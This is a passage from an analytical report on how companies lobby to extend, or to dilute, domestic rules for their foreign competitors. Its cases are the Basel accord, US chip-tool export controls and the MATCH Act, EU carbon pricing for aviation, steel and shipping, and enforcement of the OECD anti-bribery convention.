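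Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the United States proposed the Basel Accord to solve a domestic political problem. Congress wanted safer banks, and the banks didn't want to lose business to foreign competitors. A common standard could satisfy both by shifting some of the cost to foreign banks, mainly Japanese ones. They note that other governments agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to make the status quo unsustainable. If those governments had all expected to gain, they might have agreed without that pressure.

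The other reading is that governments wanted a safer banking system. The accord, as quoted in another Cato Institute paper, aimed both to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce "competitive inequality" between banks. The debt crisis had shown that many large banks had too little capital, and a failure in one country could hurt banks elsewhere. The new rule also forced some big American banks to raise capital, which a plan designed only to handicap Japanese banks would not have done.

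Oatley and Nabors's reading better explains why the United States wanted other countries bound and how it got them to agree. But the pressure doesn't show that Japan lost overall, because governments may fight over the terms of a deal even when they all expect to gain from it. The concession on shares also made the rule easy for Japanese banks to meet while the Tokyo stock market was booming. After share prices collapsed from 1990, the banks lost much of that capital and cut their lending abroad. The collapse hurt them badly, but the American negotiators could hardly have planned it.

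More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard. The second Cato paper says critics widely think it failed to achieve its stated aims. It could not have fully equalised competition, because Japanese banks could also raise money cheaply from shareholders at home, which the standard did not address.

### Control of a supply chain: chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. The rule bound three large US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit, etch and inspect the thin layers that make up a chip. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them in deposition and etching. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography, which prints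 the circuit patterns.

In comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), a US trade group, urged the bureau to do everything possible to get allied governments to adopt similar controls. It cited provisions of Dutch and Japanese law that would let those governments act, and a 2018 US law directing the President to seek allies' cooperation on such controls. If allies would not adopt them, the association wanted temporary permission for US companies to sell equipment and services for civilian use wherever foreign firms offered comparable ones. The association mainly represents chip companies, but its requests also covered chipmaking tools.

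The association was wary of simply applying US law abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The association warned that foreign companies would avoid the rule by replacing the American parts, so US suppliers would lose business and the controls would become less effective. Its members stood to gain more from Dutch and Japanese laws than from a broader US law.

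In late January 2023 the United States reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on semiconductor export controls. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls it a deal, although some officials preferred "understanding" because the details were unsettled. Both allies introduced controls later that year, the Netherlands despite criticising the American restrictions.

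This did not satisfy US companies. The bureau revised its rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In its comments on the revised rules, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) complained that allied alignment had fallen "well short of the rhetoric". Allies had put similar products on their control lists but had not copied the American restrictions on particular customers and uses. The association asked the US government to lift controls where appropriate as technology changed. It also asked the bureau to license a company's product more quickly once the bureau had licensed a competitor's.

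The toolmakers' association, SEMI, was less likely to campaign for extending the controls to foreign competitors, because its members include foreign toolmakers, which would not welcome this. SEMI (2023) warned of the risks of "unilateral and broad controls" but did not call on allies to adopt them.

Repairs became one of the main complaints. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance and new parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American companies could not service tools in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could. According to the article, servicing in China can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income.

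US rules briefly became stricter in September 2025, when the bureau extended its restrictions to more companies affiliated with Chinese firms on its blacklist. Applied Materials warned in a securities filing that the change would further limit its sales of products, parts and services to some Chinese customers. It expected to lose about $600 million in revenue in its 2026 financial year. The government suspended the rule after talks between President Trump and President Xi, and S and Chakravarty reported for Reuters that the company expected to recover about that amount. This relief came within weeks, while the campaign for allied controls had been going on for years.

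Gary Dickerson, the chief executive of Applied Materials, still complained that foreign competitors could sell to Chinese companies that his could not serve. According to the market research firm TrendForce, the company said the restrictions had closed off about 10 percent of the Chinese market in its 2024 financial year and more than twice that in 2025. The company may well have lost sales in China, but its quarterly filing (Applied Materials, 2026) reports total revenue of $9.1 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, 25 percent more than a year earlier.

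### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, the office of US Congressman Michael Baumgartner announced the MATCH Act in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The bill would give allied countries 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools, including controls on servicing. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement published by Senate Democrats that the existing situation "puts American companies last" and promised them a level playing field.

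US toolmakers had reasons to be less enthusiastic about the bill than the senators speaking on their behalf. It would put existing controls into law, so that a future administration could not relax them without Congress. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and companies earning that much there might prefer to keep the chance of looser rules. The first version also contained new nationwide restrictions on an etching technology that Lam and Tokyo Electron sell. Legislators removed them after manufacturers objected, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026). The revised bill also no longer required officials to refuse every application for a servicing licence.

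The United States could gain more than its toolmakers would from extending the controls to ASML. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the lithography machine makers ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets. No big US toolmaker sells comparable machines. A Chinese factory that can't get lithography machines may also need fewer American etching tools, so the extension could reduce sales at Lam and Applied Materials. Restrictions on Tokyo Electron would help them much more directly.

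The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July, supporters moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the Chinese government's objections. Negotiations over adding the measures to the defence bill were still going on in late November.

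The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). His immediate aim was to have it removed from the defence bill, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*). By 1 December the Netherlands had won the support of the European Commission and major EU countries, and Brussels was considering how to retaliate, according to The Hague Insider (2026, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*).

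The United States has tried this before and failed. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is less likely to fail, partly because the allies have had years of warning and partly because it threatens their companies' profits rather than the allies' security. The Dutch government disputes the second point and says it opposes the act in the national interest. But ASML needs American technology, so defiance would be riskier for it than it was for the pipeline builders.

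Even if the allies give in, US toolmakers will face more competition from Chinese ones, which no allied law can bind. The longer it takes to bind the Dutch and Japanese companies, the less doing so will help their American rivals. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited figures showing that Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of equipment tenders by Chinese chip factories in the first eight months of 2023. It argued that the ban on servicing had made this worse, because factories making older kinds of chips were replacing American machines they could no longer get repaired.

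### What made extension possible

Governments can more easily extend domestic rules to foreign competitors when those competitors are based in only a few countries. For chipmaking tools, the United States mainly had to persuade two governments. The bank accord needed the agreement of 12 countries, and Britain's early agreement made it hard for the others to refuse. Shrimp came from dozens of countries, so American officials had to judge each country's fishing rules, and exporters had many grounds for claiming unfair treatment.

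A government also needs to be able to withhold something the other side can't easily replace. A shrimp exporter shut out of the United States could look for buyers in Europe or Japan, but a large international bank could hardly give up both New York and London. American chip technology gives the United States strong leverage for now, and the chips it helps make could also provide leverage over AI developers. But threatening to cut off technology gives foreign companies a reason to find substitutes, whereas exporters can't create another American market.

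Finally, outsiders have to be able to check whether competitors are following the rule. Inspectors can look for a turtle excluder device in port, but they can't easily tell whether the crew disables it at sea. Observers on tuna boats solved that problem. Banks report their capital, but countries can disagree about what counts as capital, as Japan's concession on shares showed. Lithography machines are easier to track because they are large and their makers know who bought them. Repairs are harder to monitor because, as ChinaTalk notes, the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are mostly Chinese and could keep working on them after their employers pulled out.

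## Carbon rules for airlines, ships and steel: weaker global rules, border charges and a stalled treaty

Airlines, steelmakers and shipping lines that pay for their carbon emissions in Europe have long complained that many of their competitors do not. They have asked for different remedies, and not all of them wanted foreign competitors to face a rule as strict as the European one.

The European rule is the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), which limits total emissions from the industries it covers. A company must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) it emits. It can buy allowances at auction or from other companies, and governments give some industries free allowances for part of their emissions.

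### Airlines: a cheap global scheme in place of an expensive regional one

In 2008 the EU decided to bring aviation into the ETS from 2012. The law covered every flight into or out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Foreign airlines were included, so Air China needed allowances for the whole flight from Beijing to Frankfurt. European airlines still paid on a larger share of their business, because most of their flights began or ended in Europe.

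Foreign governments objected, and China put pressure on Airbus, which did not have to buy allowances itself. In March 2012 Airbus's chief executive, Tom Enders, said that China had suspended orders for aircraft worth $12 billion. The charge came to only about €2 per passenger on a flight from China. Enders and the heads of eight airlines and engine makers, including Lufthansa, Air France and British Airways, asked European leaders for a compromise, arguing that "only a global solution" would work, according to a Reuters report in Arab News. An environmental group called the threat empty and pointed to Airbus's booming profits. Later that year, the US Congress allowed the transport secretary to bar American airlines from complying.

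The EU then suspended the charge for flights to and from other parts of the world, to give the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) time to agree on a global measure. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, attributes the suspension mainly to pressure from China and the United States. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

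CORSIA does not limit emissions. Airlines buy credits from projects that claim to avoid or remove emissions elsewhere, such as by protecting a forest, and they need credits only for the industry's growth above a baseline. The share of its emissions that an airline must offset is

(E − B) / E

where E is the industry's emissions on the covered routes that year and B is 85 percent of its 2019 emissions on the same routes. ICAO (2025) put E at 361.2 million tonnes for 2024 and B at 305.5 million, which gives 15.4 percent. Every airline on those routes has to offset that share, whether or not its own emissions grew.

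An EU allowance cost €73 on average in 2025, according to *Flying blind* (Miele, 2026), a report from the campaign group Transport & Environment. A broker quoted in S&P Global's *South Korean airlines target price-driven intermediary CORSIA procurement* expected CORSIA credits to cost $13 to $15 by the end of 2026. The estimates of operating costs below come from *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* and *ICAO Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA)*, both by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

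| | ETS | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Price per tonne | €73 | $15 |
| Share of a flight's emissions that needs paying for | 100 percent (from 2026) | 15.4 percent (2024) |
| Cost for a flight that emits 100 tonnes | €7,300 | $231 |
| Share of airlines' operating costs, 2024–2026 | 4–6 percent | 0.07–0.15 percent |

For each tonne emitted, the ETS therefore costs an airline more than 30 times as much as CORSIA. Some estimates put the price of CORSIA credits higher, but the gap remains large. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents most of the world's airlines, expects CORSIA to cost them $4 billion to $5 billion for 2024 to 2026. IATA's *Position Paper on the 2026–2027 Review of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) puts the cost of the ETS at about €5 billion for 2026 alone.

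CORSIA's advantage is its wide coverage. Brazzola says it applies to about 60 percent of international aviation emissions, and IATA expects 85 percent from 2027, when most countries have to take part. The ETS has left most emissions from flights departing Europe unpriced, because it exempts long-haul flights. Wide coverage could in principle make up for a low price. Airlines had to offset about 55.6 million tonnes for 2024, slightly more than all aviation emissions under the ETS in 2023. But the two figures are comparable only if each credit stands for a real tonne of CO2, and Miele argues that most available credits do not.

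### Why budget airlines changed their minds

Some airlines did ask for the strict rule to cover their competitors. Ryanair, easyJet and Wizz Air wanted the ETS to apply to all international flights to and from the EU, according to *Policy Overview* by InfluenceMap, which tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy. These airlines fly mostly within Europe and already paid for most of their emissions. By Miele's estimate, Ryanair avoided 26 percent of its potential carbon costs in 2025 through exemptions and free allowances, while Lufthansa avoided 72 percent and Air France 82 percent. Extending the ETS would have cost the budget airlines much less than their long-haul competitors.

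The European Parliament supported extending the EU Emissions Trading System to all departing flights, but Lufthansa and Air France-KLM opposed this. The law adopted in 2023 left long-haul flights exempt.

The budget airlines then changed their position. In March 2025 Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, called for the ETS to be aligned with CORSIA, and easyJet began to ask for a stronger CORSIA instead of a wider ETS. Ryanair switched well before the fuel crisis caused by the war in Iran, which Brazzola describes airlines using to argue for weaker climate rules. The budget airlines may instead have switched because the domestic rule had become more expensive just as the chance of extending it had faded. Airlines' free allowances fell by a quarter in 2024 and by half in 2025, and ended in 2026. In the two-firm model, a heavier rule makes repeal more attractive relative to extension.

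IATA now asks the EU to apply CORSIA to all international routes, including those between European countries, and not to extend the ETS to long-haul flights. Since CORSIA would replace the ETS on flights such as Paris to Rome, this is close to asking for repeal. IATA marked CORSIA's anniversary with *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026), yet its position paper opposes extra EU quality criteria for CORSIA credits. IATA objects that only European airlines would have to meet them. That is a fair point about competition, but IATA does not use the paper to ask ICAO to adopt stricter criteria for everyone.

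In July 2026 the European Commission concluded that CORSIA was still too weak. It proposed that from 2029 the ETS also cover flights leaving the EEA for destinations within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's geographical centre. GreenAir News takes Frankfurt as the centre, which would include flights to Istanbul and Dubai but exclude those to the United States, China, India and Brazil. Airlines could deduct what they paid under CORSIA, and the Commission would review the arrangement in 2032.

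The distance limit is partly about competition between airports. If the ETS covered every departing flight, a passenger flying from Berlin to Bangkok could avoid much of the charge by changing planes in Istanbul instead of Frankfurt. Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) explains that the Commission chose the routes most vulnerable to such diversion. Under its proposal, the Berlin to Istanbul flight would need allowances but the Frankfurt to Bangkok flight would not. That should help Lufthansa compete with Turkish Airlines, but the European airlines' association still criticised the plan. Its members also fly the shorter routes, and it had been asking for a cheaper ETS.

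ICAO (2026) also objected, warning that the extension would undermine its own scheme, CORSIA. The US transport department was "deeply concerned", although the proposal exempted all flights to the United States. The German trade site airliners.de reported in *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* that Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whose main airports lie within the 5,000 kilometres, argued at ICAO in November for CORSIA as the only climate measure. Some EU governments had already, in a statement to the Council of the EU (2026), defended the existing split between the two schemes as a "carefully calibrated balance". The Parliament and member states still have to agree on the final law.

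### Steel and cement: a charge at the border

Steelmakers had no equivalent of ICAO. Dozens of countries make steel, and China makes more than half of it, so a global carbon price looked unattainable. But the EU could impose a border charge through its own legislation alone. Lakshmi Mittal, who then ran ArcelorMittal, called for such a charge in 2017.

The European steel and cement associations later supported a border charge, provided their members kept their free allowances for years as well. Free allowances also protect a producer's exports, which a border charge does not, and the charge was untested. A foreign company with both clean and dirty plants could reduce the charge it owed, without cutting its emissions, by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

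Combining free allowances with a border charge could have given European producers an advantage over foreign ones. Suppose a European mill and a foreign one both emit 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and an allowance costs €75 per tonne of CO2. Free allowances cover emissions up to a benchmark based on the cleanest European plants, say 1.4 tonnes. The European mill then pays for only 0.6 tonnes, or €45 per tonne of steel. If importers had to pay for all their emissions, the charge on foreign steel would be €150, more than three times as much. In the two-firm model, the European mill would therefore earn more than if carbon had no price.

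The EU avoided this by reducing the border charge to reflect the free allowances. Under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), the charge on a tonne of imported steel is

(emissions − remaining free allowances) × ETS price − carbon price paid abroad

The remaining free allowances shrink each year until they disappear in 2034. In the example, they cover 1.365 tonnes in 2026, so the importer and the European mill each pay about €48. Each pays about €96 in 2030 and €150 in 2034. If the foreign mill has already paid €30 for its emissions at home, the importer owes €120 in 2034.

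That deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. In 2025 China added steel, cement and aluminium to its national carbon market, and Turkey passed a law to set one up. The border charge was probably one of several reasons. But Chinese companies get most of their allowances free, so there is little to deduct.

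The main gap is exports. By 2034 the European mill will pay €150 on a tonne of steel sold in Egypt, while a competitor from a country without a carbon price pays nothing. Producers asked for a rebate on exports, but that could count as a prohibited subsidy under World Trade Organization rules. In December 2025 the Commission instead proposed a temporary fund, partly funded by the border charge, to compensate producers for some of these costs. It also proposed extending the charge to about 180 products made largely of steel or aluminium. Otherwise European manufacturers would pay more for their steel while competing with imported machinery that wasn't subject to the charge.

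CBAM has applied since January 2026 to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Its effect on trade is still hard to judge, because importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports only in February 2027. It also does not address everything steelmakers complain about, since a charge on carbon does not offset subsidies, dumping or poor labour conditions abroad. The climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, blamed these for Europe's "unlevel playing field" when the Commission presented its changes to the ETS in July 2026, S&P Global reported.

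### Shipping: a global price that most countries supported

Large ships have needed ETS allowances since 2024. The rule covers all emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of those on voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere. As with airlines, it applies to ships from any country, but a line that does most of its business in Europe pays on a larger share of its voyages.

Shipowners at first took much the same position as the airlines. In 2021 the International Chamber of Shipping and the European shipowners' association asked for a global levy instead of the ETS, according to InfluenceMap. The Danish broadcaster DR later reported that Maersk, the Danish container line, had lobbied its government against fully including shipping in the ETS. But by 2023 the European association supported the ETS reform. InfluenceMap concludes that the shipping industry's opposition did not weaken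 the Commission's proposal for shipping, while the airlines' opposition did weaken the one for aviation.

The global rule Maersk requested was also much stricter than the one airlines supported. In June 2021 it proposed a worldwide tax of $150 per tonne of CO2, more than twice the price of an EU allowance at the time. It soon began ordering ships that could run on methanol, which costs more than oil. A high carbon price everywhere would make those ships more competitive, so Maersk may have wanted to raise its rivals' costs as well as hold them to the same rules.

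In April 2025 the UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. It set two targets for the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel produces per unit of energy, both tightening from 2028 to 2035. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

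For a ship whose fuel matches the 2008 average, the looser target requires a cut of 4 percent in 2028 and the stricter one a cut of 17 percent. The cost per tonne emitted is then

0.04 × $380 + 0.13 × $100 = $28

By 2030, when the targets are 8 and 21 percent, it rises to $43. If the prices stayed the same, it would reach $127 in 2035, when the targets are 30 and 43 percent. On voyages within Europe, the global rule would be much cheaper than the ETS at first and could later become more expensive. On a voyage between Europe and Asia, where the ETS charges for half the emissions, the two would cost about the same by 2030. These figures exclude a separate EU fuel standard, which adds to the cost of sailing to Europe.

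The IMO was due to adopt the framework in October 2025. The United States threatened tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that supported it, and members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. European shipowners were also divided. Several large Greek owners had criticised the framework, and Greece abstained.

Despite the delay, the framework still seemed viable after talks in early September 2026. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the text had survived largely intact, although the United States and several oil producers had pushed to weaken it. But a working group in November failed to agree on a text, and some delegations argued that mandatory payments fell outside the treaty the framework was meant to amend. On 30 November, Ship & Bunker reported in *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends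 MEPC 85* (2026) that the IMO had reassigned the day reserved for the vote to further talks.

Countries ended the talks on 4 December without adopting the rules. Most still supported the two fuel targets and the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the issue could make the rules harder to put into practice (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

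Members instead approved an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. A single target would at first replace the two and later split, but the outline gives neither the date of the split nor the size of the cuts. Companies that missed a target could invest in projects to reduce shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund. They could earn a return on these investments, so they might profit from missing the target. Ships would have to comply from 2030 rather than 2028.

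The two-firm model doesn't explain this outcome well, because the main opponents were the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, not the shipping lines' competitors. Many of these countries sell the fuel that the framework was meant to replace, and the support of large shipping lines gave them no reason to give way. The threats of economic pressure were also aimed at countries that wanted to join, whereas the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were aimed at countries that stayed out.

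### Telling extension from dilution

An airline and a shipping line can both call for a global solution but want very different things. A firm is asking for extension if it wants its competitors to face a rule similar to or stricter than its own. It is asking for dilution if it wants a weaker rule to replace its own, even if the new rule would bind many more companies. One can tell which a firm wants by comparing the rule it seeks abroad with the one it faces at home, and checking what would happen to the domestic rule.

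In the two-firm model, dilution is tempting because the home firm can profit more from a weak global rule than from full extension of its domestic rule. Suppose a global rule costing both firms 2 per unit replaces the domestic rule that cost the home firm 12. The home firm's profit rises from 484 to 860, an increase equal to 90 percent of what it would gain from repeal. Full extension would raise its profit only to 676. The foreign firm would lose 296, compared with 480 under full extension, so it has less reason to resist. Politicians may also find it easier to vote for a weak global agreement than for repeal.

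By this test, the budget airlines' request until 2025 was for extension, because they wanted long-haul flights to face the price they already paid. IATA's current request is for dilution, despite the wider coverage. At $15 a credit, offsetting 55.6 million tonnes cost airlines worldwide about $0.8 billion for 2024, while Miele estimates that carbon pricing on all flights departing Europe would have cost €12.7 billion in 2025. The 35 chief executives who in 1998 urged the Senate to ratify the bribery convention were asking for extension, since the treaty required a ban similar to the FCPA's and left the FCPA in place.

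The test classifies a demand but can't establish the motive behind it. The airlines that wrote to European leaders in 2012 may have thought a weak global scheme was the most they could get, and the EU also settled for one. A company may also reasonably object to paying under two systems for the same trip, although a deduction like the one the Commission proposed for CORSIA would solve that problem without weakening either rule.

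Shipping is harder to classify because which rule is stricter could change over time. Under the original framework, a shipping line that wanted the global price to replace the ETS would have been asking for a weaker rule in 2028 and possibly a stricter one by 2035. Replacement could become a real option, because EU law requires the Commission to review the shipping part of the ETS if the IMO adopts a global price. The outline approved in December 2026 contains no targets to compare with the ETS. When negotiators set them, shipping lines that want extension will probably push for steep cuts and payments into a fund, while those that want dilution will probably prefer low targets and the option to invest.

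## Whether the bribery treaty levelled the field

On paper, the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention came close to fully extending the US ban on foreign bribery to foreign competitors, but how much it helped US exporters depended on whether governments enforced the new laws. The United States was the main enforcer for most of the next three decades.

### American prosecutors and foreign companies

Brewster counts 40 US enforcement cases under the FCPA between 1977 and 1996, and 428 between 1997 and 2016. The ten largest penalties averaged under $10 million in the first period and $484 million in the second. Seven of the ten largest in the second period were imposed on foreign companies, including the German engineering group Siemens, which paid $800 million in 2008, and the French company Alstom, which paid $772 million in 2014.

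Brewster argues that the treaty made it practical for American prosecutors to pursue foreign companies as well as American ones. Before 1997, prosecutors went easy on American companies because foreign competitors could still bribe legally. Prosecutors already had power over foreign companies with securities registered in the United States, but using it would have meant punishing a German company, for example, for something German law allowed. Germany would probably have protested, and investigators would have struggled to get evidence from it. Once Germany had banned foreign bribery itself, it had little ground for protest, and the treaty obliged it to help. American businesses then had less reason to attack the American law against foreign bribery, because prosecutors could also pursue their foreign competitors.

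The Siemens case fits this account well. Germany and the United States announced their settlements in parallel, and Siemens paid the German authorities about as much as it paid the American ones.

The timing fits less well. Brewster writes that the US government opened more than 75 investigations in 1998, the year after governments signed the treaty. But an article she cites for the number of cases appeared in March 1997, nine months before the signing. American officials seem to have already been taking more interest in the law, perhaps because they expected a treaty.

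The largest increase in cases came in the late 2000s, which suggests another cause, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and report on internal controls, and a company that checks its books more closely will find more bribes. Brewster accepts that the act gave prosecutors new tools and arguably led to the surge. The act also covers foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, so it could have exposed some of their bribes without any treaty. But it could not make foreign governments hand over evidence or tolerate the prosecution of their largest exporters. Sarbanes-Oxley probably brought more bribes to light, and the treaty made it easier to act on those paid by foreign companies.

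The claim that prosecuting foreign companies maintained American business support is harder to defend. The US Chamber of Commerce was asking for a weaker FCPA in 2010, two years after the Siemens settlement. Ten large fines are also weak evidence about the other 418 cases. *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) provides better evidence that enforcement reached foreign competitors. It counts 231 cases of alleged bribery between 2000 and 2019 in which US authorities were the first to act against a company from one foreign country over bribes in another.

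### What other governments did

A foreign company usually had less to fear from its own government than an American company did. By the end of 2021, the treaty's members had sanctioned 264 companies for foreign bribery in criminal cases, and the United States had sanctioned 155 of them (OECD 2022). The table shows the 11 members with the largest exports.

| Country | Share of world exports | Companies sanctioned | Individuals sanctioned |
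|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 155 | 122 |
| Germany | 7.3% | 12 | 354 |
| Japan | 3.3% | 2 | 13 |
| France | 3.2% | 23 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 3.1% | 16 | 25 |
| Netherlands | 3.1% | 9 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 9 | 25 |
| Italy | 2.5% | 9 | 19 |
| Ireland | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 2.2% | 4 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 2.1% | 12 | 14 |

For each percentage point of its share of world exports, the United States had sanctioned about 17 companies, France 7, Germany fewer than 2 and Japan fewer than 1. The US figure is slightly inflated because it includes foreign companies. Germany has mostly pursued individuals, and its count includes people whose cases prosecutors dropped after they met conditions such as paying money to a charity.

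By the end of 2024, members had sanctioned 315 companies and 752 individuals for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They were sanctioning about 17 companies a year, up from about 12 before 2022, but only 22 individuals a year, down from about 30. The OECD thinks the rise for companies reflects wider use of settlements without a trial. Sixteen of the 46 members had never reported a sanction of any kind for foreign bribery.

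Some governments have improved their laws without using them much. Belgium extended its time limits for prosecution and made it easier to hold companies liable, but it convicted only five individuals and sanctioned no companies after its 2013 review, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD*. By November 2025 Spain had fully carried out 15 of the OECD's 70 recommendations and done nothing on 34, according to National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* rated 43 members and four large exporters outside the treaty and found enforcement at a historic low, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Transparency International Foreign Bribery Enforcement at Historic Low*.

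*Transnational Legal Spillover*, by Acorn and Allen, tested whether American cases push other governments to act, since a country might rather collect a fine itself than let Washington collect it. After accounting for how much each country exported to corrupt markets, the paper found that an FCPA case against one of a country's companies no longer predicted that the country would start enforcing its own law. Governments have at least begun to work together on large cases. A summary by anticor.world (2026) describes an OECD study of 31 coordinated settlements between December 2008 and March 2026, starting with the Siemens case.

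The treaty thus gave US exporters competitors who ran some risk when they bribed, but much of that risk came from American prosecutors.

### Whether bribery moved to companies outside the treaty

China, the world's largest exporter, has not joined the treaty. Neither have Hong Kong, India or Singapore, each of which accounts for more than 2 percent of world trade, according to Transparency International. China has banned bribing foreign officials since 2011, but there is little sign that it enforces the ban. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally asked to join in 2025.

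A single unbound rival can take away most of what a treaty gives a bound firm. In the earlier example, the contract earns the winner $100 million, and a winner that bribes pays $20 million. An American company might bid for it against four companies from other OECD countries and a Chinese one. Before the treaty, all five competitors bribe, and each has a one-in-five chance of earning $80 million, for an expected profit of $16 million. After the treaty, if its members enforce it, only the Chinese company bribes, so it wins every time and its expected profit rises to $80 million. The American company gets nothing in either case. It gains from the treaty only when the Chinese company doesn't bid, because the five bound firms then compete honestly and each can expect $20 million.

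Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, build a formal model with a similar logic. Companies decide whether to enter a market and whether to bribe their way in, and each earns less as more of them enter. A treaty makes bribery riskier for the companies it covers, so fewer of them enter. That makes the market more profitable for everyone else and gives companies outside the treaty more reason to pay bribes.

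The first evidence came from Vietnam. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky 2017) used surveys of foreign investors there from 2010 to 2016. Managers are reluctant to admit to bribery, so the surveys hid the question in a list. A random half of the companies saw three harmless things they might have done to get a business licence, such as hiring a local law firm, and reported only how many they had done. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge to speed things up. The first group averaged 1.629 items and the second 1.882, which implies that about 25 percent of the companies had paid such a charge.

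Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that entered Vietnam before and after 2010, when the OECD began a round of reviews focused on whether governments enforced their laws. Among companies from treaty countries, the share that bribed fell from about 30 to 22 percent. Among companies from elsewhere, mostly Taiwan and Singapore, it rose from 21 to almost 27 percent.

After adjustment for industry and other differences between companies, bribery by outsiders had risen by 14.4 percentage points. Bribery by treaty companies had fallen by about 5 points, a change 19.3 points lower than that of outsiders. Home enforcement made a large difference. Companies from treaty countries that enforced nothing bribed about as often as before. Bribery by companies from treaty countries with at least some enforcement fell by about 8 points, a change 22.5 points lower than that of outsiders.

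Bribery by companies from outside the treaty may have risen for reasons other than displacement. Many observers thought corruption among foreign investors was growing after Vietnam joined the WTO in 2007. Jensen and Malesky suggested in Good Authority that officials may also have demanded more from these companies to replace lost income. The fall in bribery among treaty companies may be overstated, because the survey counted only direct bribes. Chapman and colleagues found that companies from countries that enforced the treaty were more likely to hide their bribes by working through Vietnamese subcontractors.

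Crippa and colleagues looked for the same pattern worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019, but used only the 658 that first came to light outside the company's home country, because a government that prosecutes its own companies vigorously will seem to have more corrupt ones. They compared countries before and after each entered the OECD's tougher round of reviews.

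Six years after a country entered that round, its companies were involved in about one fewer case a year, relative to companies from other countries. The average beforehand was only 0.74 cases a year, and a country cannot have fewer than zero, so some of the relative drop probably came from a rise in cases elsewhere.

To separate the two effects, the researchers measured how strongly companies from reviewed countries competed with outsiders in each foreign market. Where they competed least, the gap between the two groups changed by about 0.0007 cases a year for each pair of countries, roughly equal to the average level. Where they competed most, it changed by 0.002. If companies from reviewed countries cut their bribery equally everywhere, the remaining 0.0013 must be extra bribery by outsiders, almost twice the reduction by companies from reviewed countries.

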